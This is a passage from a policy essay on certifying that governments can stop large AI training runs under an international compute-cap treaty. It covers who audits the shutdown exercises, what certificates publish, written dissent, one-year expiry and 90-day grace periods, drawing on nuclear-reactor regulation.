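**Private auditors** could work across borders, and governments could replace a firm that did poor work. States already rely on companies for some checks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions that airlines verify passenger lists and banks verify customers' identities. New laws in Illinois and California also give private auditors a role in checking AI developers, but these laws concern companies, and neither state can order an audit of federal sanctions plans. Auditors could still check the operator's side of an exercise, such as whether the shutdown controls work and whether the night engineer's phone number is correct. An auditor may hesitate to fail a client that pays it, so it would be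 better if the treaty body chose and paid the firm.

Since no candidate does well on all four tests, members would do better to divide the work. They would write the standard into the agreement. MIRI's technical body, or something like it, would run the exercise, using a scenario written by experts from several countries, as in Jordan. A panel of American, Chinese and third-country evaluators would judge the exercise with help from the security institutes, and political leaders would decide whether to raise the cap.

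Secret evidence would remain a problem. The panel could give a government's own cleared inspectors a list of questions, such as how many of 50 randomly chosen entries on the sanctions list were correct, and receive only the answers. Rivals would still have to decide how much to trust those answers, so the certificate should distinguish results the panel saw itself from those it accepted on the inspectors' word.

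### The terms of a certificate

The panel should publish the standard, the date, the amount of notice, the names of the evaluators and the result on each pass mark. It should withhold the exact response time, the names on the sanctions list and any weakness that officials have not yet fixed. It should also publish every attempt, because a government that could hide its failures could eventually get a certificate by luck. A state with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The panel should publish at least 30 days before the decision on the cap, to give outsiders time to object.

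Any evaluator should be able to dissent in writing. The Department of Energy's review reports include a section for minority opinions, which goes to the official who approves the restart. A similar rule might have kept the FEMA director at Shoreham from resigning over one sentence. For a compute cap, the panel should publish the dissent with any secrets removed and answer it before leaders decide. A single dissent should not block the certificate, because every country on the panel would then have a veto.

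Certificates should last a year at most, because as clusters grow, governments have less time to stop a run. Suppose a government can stop a run ten hours after it begins, and the largest cluster has 10,000 H100s, which need 69 hours to reach 10^24 FLOP. If that cluster doubled in size every six months, the rate at which Gan assumes computing grows, the same run would take 17 hours after one year and less than nine after 18 months, so it would finish before the government could stop it. A certificate should lapse early if the largest cluster doubles in size, if a court strikes down one of the powers used in the exercise, or if a reorganisation replaces the officials who took part.

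A state that failed would have 90 days to make repairs. During that time, training runs already under way above the lower cap could continue, but no new runs above that cap could start. Missing the retest would count as failing it, and falsifying evidence would end the certificate immediately.

American reactor rules have a similar grace period. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds a plant's emergency preparedness inadequate, the plant has four months to correct the deficiencies, after which the NRC decides whether to shut the reactor down. A regulator with that choice may well leave a valuable plant running, as the NRC did at Indian Point. A compute-cap agreement should reverse the default, so that the lower cap after a second failure applies automatically unless a large majority of the other members vote against it.
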